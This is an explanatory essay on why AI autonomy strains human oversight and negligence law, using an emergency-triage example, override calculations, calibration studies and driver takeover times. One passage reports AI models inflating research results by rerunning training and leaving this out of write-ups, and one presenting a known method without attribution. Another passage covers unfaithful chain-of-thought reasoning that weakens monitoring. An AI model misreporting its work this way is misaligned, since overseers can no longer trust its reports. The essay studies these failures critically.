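# Why autonomous decision-making makes human oversight and duty of care hard to apply to AI systems

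## What do human oversight and duty of care mean?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and can correct, stop or reject what it does. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm particular people. Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause by breaching this duty. Both ideas are relevant when an AI system harms someone and a person was responsible for monitoring it.

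Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI system to decide the order in which patients see a doctor. The system reads each new patient's notes and vital signs and assigns them a place in the queue within a second or two. A nurse supervises from a screen and can move anyone up. One evening the system puts a man with a head injury near the bottom, and the nurse leaves him there. Three hours later he collapses with a bleed on the brain that earlier surgery would have stopped, and he sues the hospital. A court must decide whether the nurse should have overridden the system, which means rejecting, correcting or stopping its output. The judge will want to know what she could see, how long she had, how many other patients were on her screen, and whether anything about the man's place in the queue should have looked wrong to her.

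### Forms of oversight

Engineers and lawyers usually classify oversight by the person's position relative to the system's "loop" of operation. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) set out the common terms in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. With a human in the loop, a person takes an active part in each cycle, so the nurse would have to approve each placement before the patient joined the queue. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a supervisor steps in when necessary, which is the nurse's actual position. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without direct human input, and the staff learn what it did only afterwards, if at all.

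A person's place in the loop doesn't settle how much she can change, though. Chiodo and colleagues try to pin that down with a tool from computability theory, the oracle machine: a program that at certain points puts a question to an outside source, the "oracle", and carries on with the answer. In their model the human is the oracle. They call a question a real query only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. Pressing an emergency stop, which leaves no output at all, does not count as a different output. They then sort systems by the number of real queries, and illustrate the result with a route planner for drivers:

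- No real queries: "trivial monitoring". The planner offers one route and the driver takes it or ignores it. Whoever is watching, the machine computes the same thing, and the person can only halt it.
- Exactly one, at the very end: "endpoint action". The planner offers several routes (fastest, most fuel-efficient) and the driver's choice becomes the output.
- More than one, with no limit fixed in advance: "involved interaction". The driver types that she wants to visit her sibling, the planner asks when and what she needs to bring, and it may end up suggesting the train.

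Sign-off can be a weak safeguard. A reviewer (the person who checks an AI's outputs or supervises its actions) may approve every decision and still be a trivial monitor if she can only answer yes or no. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, because each real query gives the person another chance to catch a problem before it reaches the output. They acknowledge that this makes the process less predictable, since it can branch at every extra human answer. Their formal model also leaves out time, because an oracle by definition answers instantly. A nurse needs time to answer, and a queueing system that consulted her a dozen times about each patient would defeat its purpose.

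### The elements of negligence

In common-law countries, whose legal systems grew out of English law, the injured man has to prove four things. First, the defendant owed him a duty of care. Second, the defendant breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the care a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken. Third, the breach caused the harm, which courts usually test by asking whether he would have escaped it if the defendant had taken proper care. Fourth, he suffered damage of a kind that the law compensates and that was foreseeable, meaning a reasonable person would have anticipated it. The claim fails if any of the four is missing. For example, if the bleed was already untreatable when the man arrived, the hospital would not be liable for it, however careless its supervision was.

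The modern duty of care comes from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which the House of Lords decided in 1932. May Donoghue drank a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought for her in a Paisley café. She said the remains of a snail came out of the bottle and that she fell ill. Because the friend had paid, she had no contract with anyone, and the manufacturer argued that he therefore owed her nothing. The Lords disagreed by three to two. Lord Atkin reasoned that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours" by what they do or fail to do, and he defined neighbours as anyone so closely affected by their conduct that they ought to have that person in mind. CLEBC's *Donoghue v. Stevenson The Immortal Snail 90th Anniversary Conference Papers* (2023), from a Canadian legal-education body, credit the case with laying the basis of negligence law in common-law jurisdictions worldwide.

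The law on failing to act matters here because a supervisor's mistake is nearly always of that kind. English courts are reluctant to hold people liable for merely not helping a stranger, but that reluctance does not extend to a nurse whose job is to watch a queue of patients, because the nurse is not a stranger to them.

Civil-law countries such as France and Germany reach broadly similar results through fault rules in their civil codes, which require anyone who causes damage through their own fault to make it good. French law does not treat duty as a separate element.

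### Whether a duty exists, and what care it requires

Courts split the accusation "they breached their duty of care" into two questions. They ask first whether the defendant owed this person any care at all, and only then how much care the situation called for. *Donoghue* dealt only with the first question. The Lords ruled on whether Mrs Donoghue would have a legal claim if her story were true, and no court ever established that there had been a snail.

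A more recent English case shows why the separation matters. Parklane Plowden's *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust (2018) UKSC 50* (2018), a note from a barristers' chambers, describes how Michael Darnley went to a hospital emergency department in Croydon in 2010 after a blow to the head. The receptionist told him he would wait four to five hours, but not that a triage nurse would see him within 30 minutes, or as soon as possible. He left after 19 minutes, deteriorated, and came back by ambulance.

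The lower courts dismissed Darnley's claim, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. Thomas (2018) reports in *Supreme Court rules that hospital receptionist owes a duty of care* that the court held both that the duty existed and that giving him the wrong information breached it. Hitchcock, in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, explains the decision's warning to other judges that they must not use facts relevant to breach to decide whether a duty existed. Hospitals have long owed a duty of care to the patients who come to them. The busy desk and the limited medical knowledge expected of a receptionist are good reasons to set a modest standard of care, but not to deny that Darnley was owed a duty.

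Separating whether a duty exists from what standard it sets also clarifies much of the discussion about AI. Nobody would seriously dispute that the hospital in the opening example owes care to the man with the head injury, and installing software to sort the queue does not change that. The existence of a duty is less certain for parties further from the patient, such as the company that trained the underlying model. For the reviewer and her employer, the difficulty is almost entirely in deciding what a reasonable nurse would have done while supervising this system, with the same screen and the same few seconds.

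### What both ideas assume about the person

Human oversight and negligence law both assume a person who has time to consider a decision, information about it, the competence to judge it, and the power to change it. Without these, nobody will use an override in time or for the right reason. Negligence law depends on them because courts measure care by what a reasonable person could have done, and do not blame a defendant for missing what any reasonable person would have missed.

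When the person overseeing an AI system cannot in practice prevent harm, oversight fails to protect anyone. Negligence law still applies, but it finds that the overseer was not careless. The injured patient must then look for someone else who was, perhaps the managers who gave one nurse too many patients to watch, or the company that built the system.

AI's speed reduces the time people have to check its decisions. Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, says that AI reaches conclusions in seconds, while people take days or months to understand and accept them. Sir Geoffrey Vos is Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge of England and Wales, and he was worried about his own profession. He predicted, without citing data, that if a judge had to check 1,000 machine-made decisions, economic and time pressure would lead the judge to approve them. Judges are trained decision-makers with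 a constitutional duty to think for themselves, so it is hard to see why a nurse on a night shift would resist that pressure for longer.

Complex systems are harder to review competently. To recognise a bad decision, a reviewer needs some idea of what a good one looks like, which is harder when the system weighs more factors than she can keep in mind or is better at the task than she is. AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, are also hard to review because each step may look sensible by itself even when the whole sequence causes harm. Checking each step separately is therefore not enough to check the overall decision.

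Opacity, the difficulty of finding out why a system produced a given output, deprives human overseers of information. The nurse can see that the man is nineteenth in the queue, but she can't tell from his position whether the system ignored a line in his notes about vomiting. To find out, she would have to assess him herself, which is the work the system was meant to save. Lawyers who later try to reconstruct what went wrong lack the same information.

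Power, by contrast, depends mostly on choices that people make about the system. Autonomy is a system's capacity to choose outputs or actions that no person specified or approved one by one. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work, partly decides how much of that capacity the system gets to use. The hospital could have required the nurse's approval before each placement took effect, or it could have given her only a switch that turns off the whole queue.

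### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

In its 130-page Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published on 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce largely rejects the conclusion suggested above, that autonomous systems are a serious problem for the law of negligence. The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce is an industry-led body supported by the Ministry of Justice. It exists to promote English law as a law for new technology, so it has some interest in finding that English law works. Vos chairs it, and according to 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*, an announcement from the chambers of one of the drafters, two other senior judges are members. Six barristers under Matthew Lavy KC wrote the text, consulting eight outside experts, and revised it after a public consultation in January and February 2026.

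The statement does not bind courts, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), a law firm's commentary, quotes the taskforce's caution that it "is not intended to be legal advice". It may still carry weight, because English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) notes. The Law Gazette reports that Lavy told the launch audience the drafters had deliberately avoided any opinion on what the law should be. They left out some subjects, including data protection. Whittaker, who sat on the expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement also leaves out the issues that arise when public authorities use AI.

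The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* summarises the January draft, in which "autonomous" meant able to generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. The draft gave autonomy three features: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the output. The final version keeps all three. The definition doesn't depend on any particular technology, so the next kind of model will not make it out of date. However, it treats as one idea several features that can vary independently. For example, a system might act without approval and still record its reasons in a form that anyone could follow, while a very opaque system might do nothing until a person agrees.

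The taskforce argues that because an AI system has no legal personality in English law, it cannot owe duties or be liable, so any responsibility must fall on people and organisations. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between the businesses that build, sell and use AI. Where there is no contract, as between an NHS patient and the company that wrote the hospital's software, negligence law applies, and judges extend it to new facts by analogy with earlier cases. Wiggin's *Liability for AI Harms* quotes the taskforce, which sees "no conceptual reason" why that should fail for AI. The taskforce adds that in many cases there is no practical difficulty either. At the launch, Lavy said that in the real world there is always a user, "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose".

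Negligence law already handles new and difficult facts, which seriously challenges the idea that autonomy makes duty of care hard to apply. *Donoghue* itself extended the law to facts that older cases had not covered. Courts already decide what a reasonable surgeon or pilot would have done in a few seconds, with poor information and a malfunctioning machine, and nobody concludes that negligence cannot be applied to surgery or flying. If AI cases are hard only because the answer depends heavily on the facts, they are hard in the same way that negligence cases have always been.

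A court can always reach a decision by analogy, but that does not mean a hospital can predict the decision or that the injured man will get any money. The taskforce also acknowledged that negligence does not appear to have been applied to AI failures so far. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the taskforce made an exception for higher levels of autonomy, where it acknowledged that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable unless tort law, the wider field to which negligence belongs, develops further.

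Lawyers who act for injured people are less confident. *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' response to the draft, warned of a "justice gap" if courts ever treated a system's self-taught behaviour as breaking the link between its makers and the harm. The draft had already said judges would be slow to do that. Lavy thinks the supposed gaps in liability are more theoretical than real.

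The taskforce's statement does not remove the problem of the nurse. It makes liability for a system's autonomous acts depend heavily on how much supervision was exercised "or should have been exercised", in a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. A judge who applies that test to the man with the head injury has to decide when a reasonable person would have stepped in, and the statement leaves that to the facts of each case.

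## When should a person override an AI's output?

A person should override an AI's output when the expected loss from following it is greater than the expected loss from the person's own alternative plus the burden of intervening. The expected loss from each option is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the harm if it is. Negligence law weighs risks against the burden of precautions in a similar way.

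Suppose the nurse in the emergency department thinks there is a 2% chance that the man with the head injury has a bleed on the brain. She scores the harm of leaving him near the bottom of the queue with a bleed at 1,000, so the expected loss from following the system is 20. Moving him up delays other patients, which she scores as an expected loss of 5, and the interruption to her work adds another 1. Since 20 is more than 6, she should move him, even though she thinks the system's placement is 98% likely to do no harm. She doesn't need to believe the AI is wrong to override it. She could also be fairly sure it is wrong and still be right not to override it, if her own alternative is no better.

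*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes an expected-value test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. To use it, a designer needs to know how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the consequences of right and wrong decisions, and how often failures happen. Designers can easily overlook the failure rate, which can reverse the answer.

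### A worked example

In an invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 of an AI's outputs. She flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. She replaces every flagged output with her own answer, which is right 80% of the time. The table shows how her review changes the number of errors for a weaker and a stronger AI.

| | AI errs on 10% of cases | AI errs on 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
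| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs she misses | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs she replaces with another wrong answer | 14 | 2.8 |
| Correct outputs she replaces with a wrong answer | 18 | 19.6 |
| Errors after review | 62 | 28.4 |

With the weaker AI, her review cuts errors from 100 to 62. With the stronger one, it raises them from 20 to about 28. She is just as good at her job in both cases, but the stronger AI makes so few errors that most of the outputs she flags are correct. Only 14 of her 112 flags catch a real error. In the other 98 cases, she replaces a right answer with one that has a 20% chance of being wrong.

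She corrects 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the AI's errors and spoils 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of its correct outputs. If e is the AI's error rate, these effects balance when 0.56e = 0.02(1 − e), so e is about 3.4%. At that rate, exactly one flag in five catches a real error, which matches her own error rate of one in five. When all errors do equal harm, she should act on a flag only if the AI is more likely to be wrong about that case than she is.

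The example generously assumes that intervening imposes no burden and that she catches the same share of errors however rare they are. With the weaker AI, she handles 160 flags to prevent 38 errors, so the review stops being worthwhile if the burden of handling each flag exceeds about a quarter of the harm from an error. This threshold doesn't include the time she spends reading the other 840 outputs.

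The assumption that she is right on 80% of the cases the AI got wrong is probably optimistic too, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people. If she were right on only half of them, errors with the weaker AI would fall to 83 instead of 62, and the break-even rate would rise to 5.4%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a related mathematical result about a person deciding how much weight to give an AI's prediction. The more the person and the AI tend to err together, the more accurate the AI must be, and the less reliable the person must be, before using the AI's prediction is sure to help.

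Researchers often use a simpler standard, on which a good reviewer accepts the AI's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for instance, adopts a definition based on telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this treats two faults as one. They cite experiments where people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests the people should have relied on the AI more. Yet the experimenters traced most of the lost performance to people accepting wrong outputs, which the usual definition counts as relying on the AI too much.

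Guo and colleagues distinguish losses caused by following the AI too often or too seldom overall from losses caused by misjudging which outputs to follow. The reviewer with the stronger AI could improve in either respect. If she ignored her own flags, errors would fall back to 20. If she learned to flag 1% of correct outputs instead of 10%, errors would fall to about 11. Telling her how reliable the system is might achieve the first improvement, but she would need better information about each case to achieve the second.

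### Unequal harms

Some errors in an emergency queue do more harm than others. A bleeding patient placed at the bottom may die, while moving up someone who could have waited usually delays the others by only a few minutes. If each of the AI's errors does ten times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces, the break-even error rate for the AI drops from 3.4% to about 0.36%, and a flag is worth acting on even if only about one in forty catches a real error. With the AI that errs on 2% of cases, her review still raises the number of errors from 20 to 28, but it cuts the total harm from 200 units to about 108. A hospital that counted only errors would therefore eliminate her job even though her review reduces harm. If her mistakes were instead ten times as harmful as the AI's, the AI would have to be wrong more than 26% of the time before her review helped.

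Debevoise & Plimpton, an American law firm, gives the example of a dermatologist and an AI that each judge 90% of moles correctly but make different mistakes. The firm suggests a biopsy whenever either flags a possible cancer, because a needless mole biopsy is a nuisance while a missed cancer can kill. This produces more errors in total but better care. The rule would suit mammograms less well, because a breast biopsy is more invasive and painful. For mammograms, the firm describes a workflow from a study in *The Lancet*. If a radiologist calls a scan normal after the AI has confidently classed it as cancerous, the radiologist gets a warning and either they or a colleague looks again, with a human still making the final decision.

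The firm disputes the assumption, which it finds in several AI regulations, that the human must be right whenever human and machine disagree. It would let the machine prevail in some cases, such as when a delivery truck pulls over because its driver has fallen asleep. It would also let machines act first, subject to override, where a person can easily reverse the decision, as a bank can by unblocking a credit card. The case of the man with the head injury doesn't meet that condition, because nobody can give him back the three hours he lost.

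Employers can also shift the threshold for overriding an AI, perhaps unintentionally. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who does best by following the AI whenever her confidence in her own answer is lower than the AI's accuracy. If she expects a penalty for relying on AI, she will ignore it in some cases where following it would have been more accurate. A hospital creates the same incentive if it blames nurses for every AI error they let through but never for overriding a correct output.

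### How opacity weakens the reviewer's signal

A reviewer's flags are useful only if she flags wrong outputs more often than correct ones. If the reviewer in the example flagged outputs at random, her review would help only when the AI's error rate was above her own, which is 20%. The more opaque the AI is, the fewer clues she has and the closer her flags come to being random.

It has several sources, which need different remedies. *Data over dialogue* (2025), on AI in medicine, uses a classification by the researcher Jenna Burrell:

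- Intentional concealment: a company keeps the training data or the design secret. Disclosure would solve this.
- Technical illiteracy: the user lacks the knowledge to interpret the model. Training might help, or an expert colleague.
- Cognitive mismatch: the way the model arrives at its output doesn't fit any terms that people can follow. Neither disclosure nor training solves this.

A system's opacity depends partly on who is trying to understand it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that nobody could understand even in principle from systems that people fail to understand in practice. An expert may understand how every part works but still face too many connections to work through, especially if the developer retrains the model every few weeks. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems trained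 on large datasets are opaque in both ways. They add that using such a system may be negligent if the user can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to danger.

Wood and Rebera's main example shows that people can sometimes override an AI's output without understanding how it was produced. A security system wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat, and nobody can tell why. A guard looks at the video, sees that the man has no weapon, and does nothing. If the same recognition software controls a weapon that selects and fires at targets by itself, the mistake may kill him before anyone looks. Wood and Rebera hope that trained judgement and intuition can make up for much of what people don't understand about their machines. That is plausible for the guard, who has his own view of the man, but less so for a reviewer who sees only the AI's output.

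A reviewer may use an AI system's confidence to decide whether to override its output. Confidence is well calibrated if outputs given an 80% chance of being right turn out right 80% of the time. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested the calibration of AI agents that write software. Three models attempted 100 programming tasks, and another agent running on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it worked. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of the solutions worked. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence in GPT-5.1 on all five of its benchmarks. Developers have since released newer models.

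In Kaddour and colleagues' results, working and broken solutions got almost the same estimates. Given one of each, the inspecting agent would have rated the working one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. This is a worse problem than overconfidence alone. A reviewer who knew that a system's estimates ran 40 points too high could subtract 40, but that wouldn't help them tell working solutions from broken ones.

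Seeing a finished solution also seemed to make the inspector more confident. On one task, an agent that had read the instructions and existing code, but not a solution, put the chance of success at 45% and correctly identified the main risk. An agent that saw the neat-looking solution put it at 82%, and the solution failed. Telling inspectors to look for bugs helped somewhat. It reduced the share of failed solutions that they rated at least 70% likely to work, from 72% to 45%. Asking several AIs did not help much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before any work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

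Many systems also write out their reasoning, which a reviewer may take for an explanation of the output, but the text may omit what produced the answer. Researchers can test this by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether a model that used the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models did so in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which found rates of faithful reasoning from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models whose developers publish their parameters. A reviewer can't tell from a fluent paragraph how faithful the reasoning is. The problem may be growing, since Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report more difficulty monitoring the reasoning of their newest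 models.

### Early errors in long tasks

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to prepare patients' discharges. At its second step, the agent reads a weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms. It calculates a drug dose from that weight at the ninth step, orders the drug at the fifteenth, and writes a letter to the patient's doctor at the twentieth. Every step after the second is correct, given the weight. The order and the letter give the same dose, so a reviewer who compares them won't notice that it is more than twice as large as it should be.

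Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. Real agents catch and fix some of their errors, so this overstates the problem, but one uncorrected error can spoil a lot of work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, both with and without internet access. An agent based on the model GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without the internet and only 21 with it. Most of the difference came from a set of linked problems in which the agent with internet access got a sign wrong early on and carried the error through.

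A person checking an AI agent's steps as they happen may not be able to tell which ones to override. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a long task usually has many valid routes to the goal, so it is often unclear what would make a single step correct. A step that looks odd may be a good shortcut. The person can judge clearly only from the final outcome, and by then an agent with access to a pharmacy's ordering system may already have ordered the drug.

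Kaddour and colleagues also asked their models to assess runs that were a quarter, half and three-quarters finished. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs and GPT's in 71%, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in those that failed. Stopping an agent whenever its estimate dropped would have ended many runs that went on to succeed. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple model to estimate confidence from features of the agent's whole run, and it beat existing methods on eight benchmarks. Methods like this may in future give reviewers more useful warnings than an agent's own estimates do.

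A supervisor who gets a good warning must still decide what to do next. *Learn then Bet* (2026) offers rules for intervening in a running agent, with a guaranteed limit on false interventions. The supervisor might end the run, hand it to a more capable model, or require a different next step. The guarantee doesn't cover whether any of these improves the result, because that depends on the application. In the override rule, a warning helps estimate p, the chance that the AI is wrong, but not q, the chance that the alternative is wrong.

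### When the expert is wrong

Chandra and colleagues' best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 physics problems in October 2026. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the team went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

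These experts were well placed to review the AI's answers because they had chosen the problems from their own fields and worked out the solutions beforehand. Yet if their answers had automatically overridden the AI's, they would have replaced correct results with incorrect ones, as the reviewer with the stronger AI mostly does. The disagreements were still valuable because they made people check again. When a reviewer can check again, doing so is better than choosing immediately between the AI's answer and her own.

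AI models can overstate their own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, but both reported better results than these. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out.

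The write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Such an omission is harder to catch than a plain falsehood. They conclude that a person would have to check all the research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

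GPT-6 Astra took Epoch's test later and got the highest score. It did so by partly rebuilding the published method, which it evidently knew from its training, and it did not mention in its write-up where the method came from. This was the same model that corrected the physicists. A reviewer can't use a single error rate for everything a model does, since a model that is nearly always right about a calculation may give a poor account of its own research.

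### The control problem

Research on automation suggests that people are less alert when errors are rare, unlike the reviewer in the worked example, who stays equally alert whatever the AI's error rate. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the job they are worst at, watching a machine that hardly ever fails. Later writers applied her argument to machine learning under the name "the control problem". They list four difficulties: people can't keep up with a fast, complicated system, they can't concentrate for long on a screen where almost nothing happens, they come to treat a system that is usually right as though it were always right, and they lose the skills they would need to take over.

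According to this argument, the most dangerous systems are very reliable but imperfect, because people become complacent about checking them. People stay alert when a system is obviously unreliable, and a nearly perfect system makes few errors for them to catch. Proponents of the argument doubt that training can eliminate this complacency. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, organisations should not give an AI high-stakes decisions until it is significantly better than human experts.

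Experiments are needed to show how often reviewers miss errors, but the worked example can test whether complacency is as harmful as the argument assumes. Suppose a complacent reviewer flags only 30% of wrong outputs and 1% of correct ones. If the AI errs in 2% of 1,000 cases, she leaves about 17 errors, compared with 28 for her vigilant colleague and 20 with no review. If all errors are equally harmful, the complacent reviewer therefore does better than either alternative. But if the AI's errors are ten times as harmful as the reviewer's, she leaves about 154 units of harm, compared with 108 for the vigilant reviewer. The control problem is therefore serious in places like emergency departments, where missing an error is far worse than intervening needlessly. In other work, a reviewer who intervenes too often may be the bigger concern.

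The proposed threshold is less convincing, because its proponents treat "better than human" and "nearly perfect" as the same standard. Debevoise & Plimpton cites reports that doctors miss between 15% and 35% of breast cancers on mammograms. An AI that missed 14% would do better than the doctors but still miss about one cancer in seven. Human review can be useful even when the AI is better on average, because a person may catch errors that the AI makes but a human wouldn't, as with the dermatologist and the moles.

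One remedy is to choose a less reliable system so that people stay alert. In the worked example this does worse, since the weaker AI with an alert reviewer leaves 62 errors and the stronger AI with no reviewer leaves 20. Defenders of this remedy mostly have in mind tools that give people information they would otherwise lack, such as crime statistics, and they urge caution even with those tools.

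Dividing up the decision is better than having a person sit and watch the software. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them, planned such a system in 2018. The software could approve simple claims but not refuse any, and staff would handle everything it didn't approve. A mistaken approval would cost the scheme some money, but no injured person would lose a claim because of the software alone. An emergency queue has no equally harmless decision to automate, because moving one patient up moves others down.

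### Outputs that are cheap to check

Bainbridge also raised the more basic question of how a human can judge which of a computer's decisions to accept when the computer is making them because human judgement isn't good enough. Sometimes a human can, because checking a result can be far easier than producing it.

Mathematical proof is the clearest case. Chandra and colleagues mention that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI released its proof in a form that a computer can check. Proof-checking software verifies that every step follows from the ones before, so mathematicians don't need to know how the AI found the proof or whether its stated reasoning was faithful. They do need to confirm that the statement in the software is the theorem they care about, but that is much less work. In the worked example,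 such a check would catch every wrong output and never flag a correct one, so it would reduce errors however good the AI already is. For the AI that errs on 2% of cases, it would cut the number of errors from 20 to 4, all of them cases where the reviewer replaced a wrong output with another wrong one.

Many tasks are harder to verify. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that these are a narrow part of research. Checks can also be less reliable than they seem. The physics problems had definite numerical answers, but checking them against the answer key was only as reliable as the key itself. Epoch's researchers could check the models' claims, but only by examining what the models had done as well as what they had written.

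Some outputs can't be checked even afterwards. Debevoise & Plimpton points out that if a bank rejects a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Other outputs may have no right answer. The firm borrows an example from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, in which an algorithm for allocating kidneys gives one patient a score of 9.542 and another 9.541. Whichever patient ranked first, a reviewer would have no error to correct.

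The nurse's position is somewhere in between. If she checked the pupils of the man with the head injury and asked him a few questions, she would learn a good deal about whether he could wait. But that would take several minutes, and eighteen people were ahead of him.

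## Can a person act in time?

A reviewer can run out of time in two ways. Sometimes the harm happens before anyone can react, as when a self-driving car leaves its lane. In other cases there is time to check any one decision, but there are too many for the available staff to check them all. The nurse in the emergency department could spend several minutes examining the man with the head injury, but she couldn't do the same for every patient in the queue. Hiring more nurses would help her, but adding a second driver to the car wouldn't help because that driver couldn't react in time either.

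### How long drivers take to regain control

Some cars drive themselves in certain conditions and signal the driver to take over when they can't handle a situation. Researchers have measured how long drivers need, often in simulators. *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* describes an experiment in which young and elderly volunteers sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 25 metres per second (56 mph). The car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary truck 100 metres ahead, and a recorded voice told the volunteer to take over. That left four seconds to steer into the next lane, where other cars were travelling 50 metres apart. Each volunteer faced the truck both with and without a distracting task.

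*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake more than 10% of the way. The table shows how far a car travels during the takeover times collected in the review, at 70 mph, the speed limit on British motorways.

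| | Takeover time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest study average | 0.69 seconds | 22 metres |
| Average in data from four car manufacturers | 1.14 seconds | 36 metres |
| Average across published studies | 2.72 seconds | 85 metres |
| Slowest study average | 19.79 seconds | 619 metres |

A car designed around the average takeover time would be unsafe for many people, because a sizeable minority of drivers take much longer. Liang and colleagues found that distracting tasks, especially mentally demanding ones, tend to lengthen takeover time, while urgent situations shorten it. Findings are mixed on whether older drivers are slower. Results from real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators, so the distances in the table are only a rough guide.

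A driver who reaches the controls may still be unable to avoid a crash. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond to the truck would have 32 metres left, but braking hard from that speed takes about 40 metres. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers braked but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. It also cites other researchers who concluded that in some situations the car should stop without asking the driver to do anything.

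Real cars may give much less warning than the simulators do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars in situations that made them drift out of their lanes. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest study average in the table.

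Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over better when they have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when the warning comes far too early, since they may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. In all these experiments, the driver's job is also easier than a reviewer's usually is, because an alarm signals when to act. The nurse has no alarm, so she must first notice that something is wrong.

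### The Knight Capital failure

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of its trading software for about 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and used no AI, but it traded too fast for anyone to check its orders one by one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

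Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the days before the failure, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how many shares had been traded, without checking whether the old function still worked. The new code reused the switch that had once turned the old function on.

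Customers' orders that reached the eighth server therefore activated the old function, which kept sending out trades after the orders were complete. It turned 212 orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

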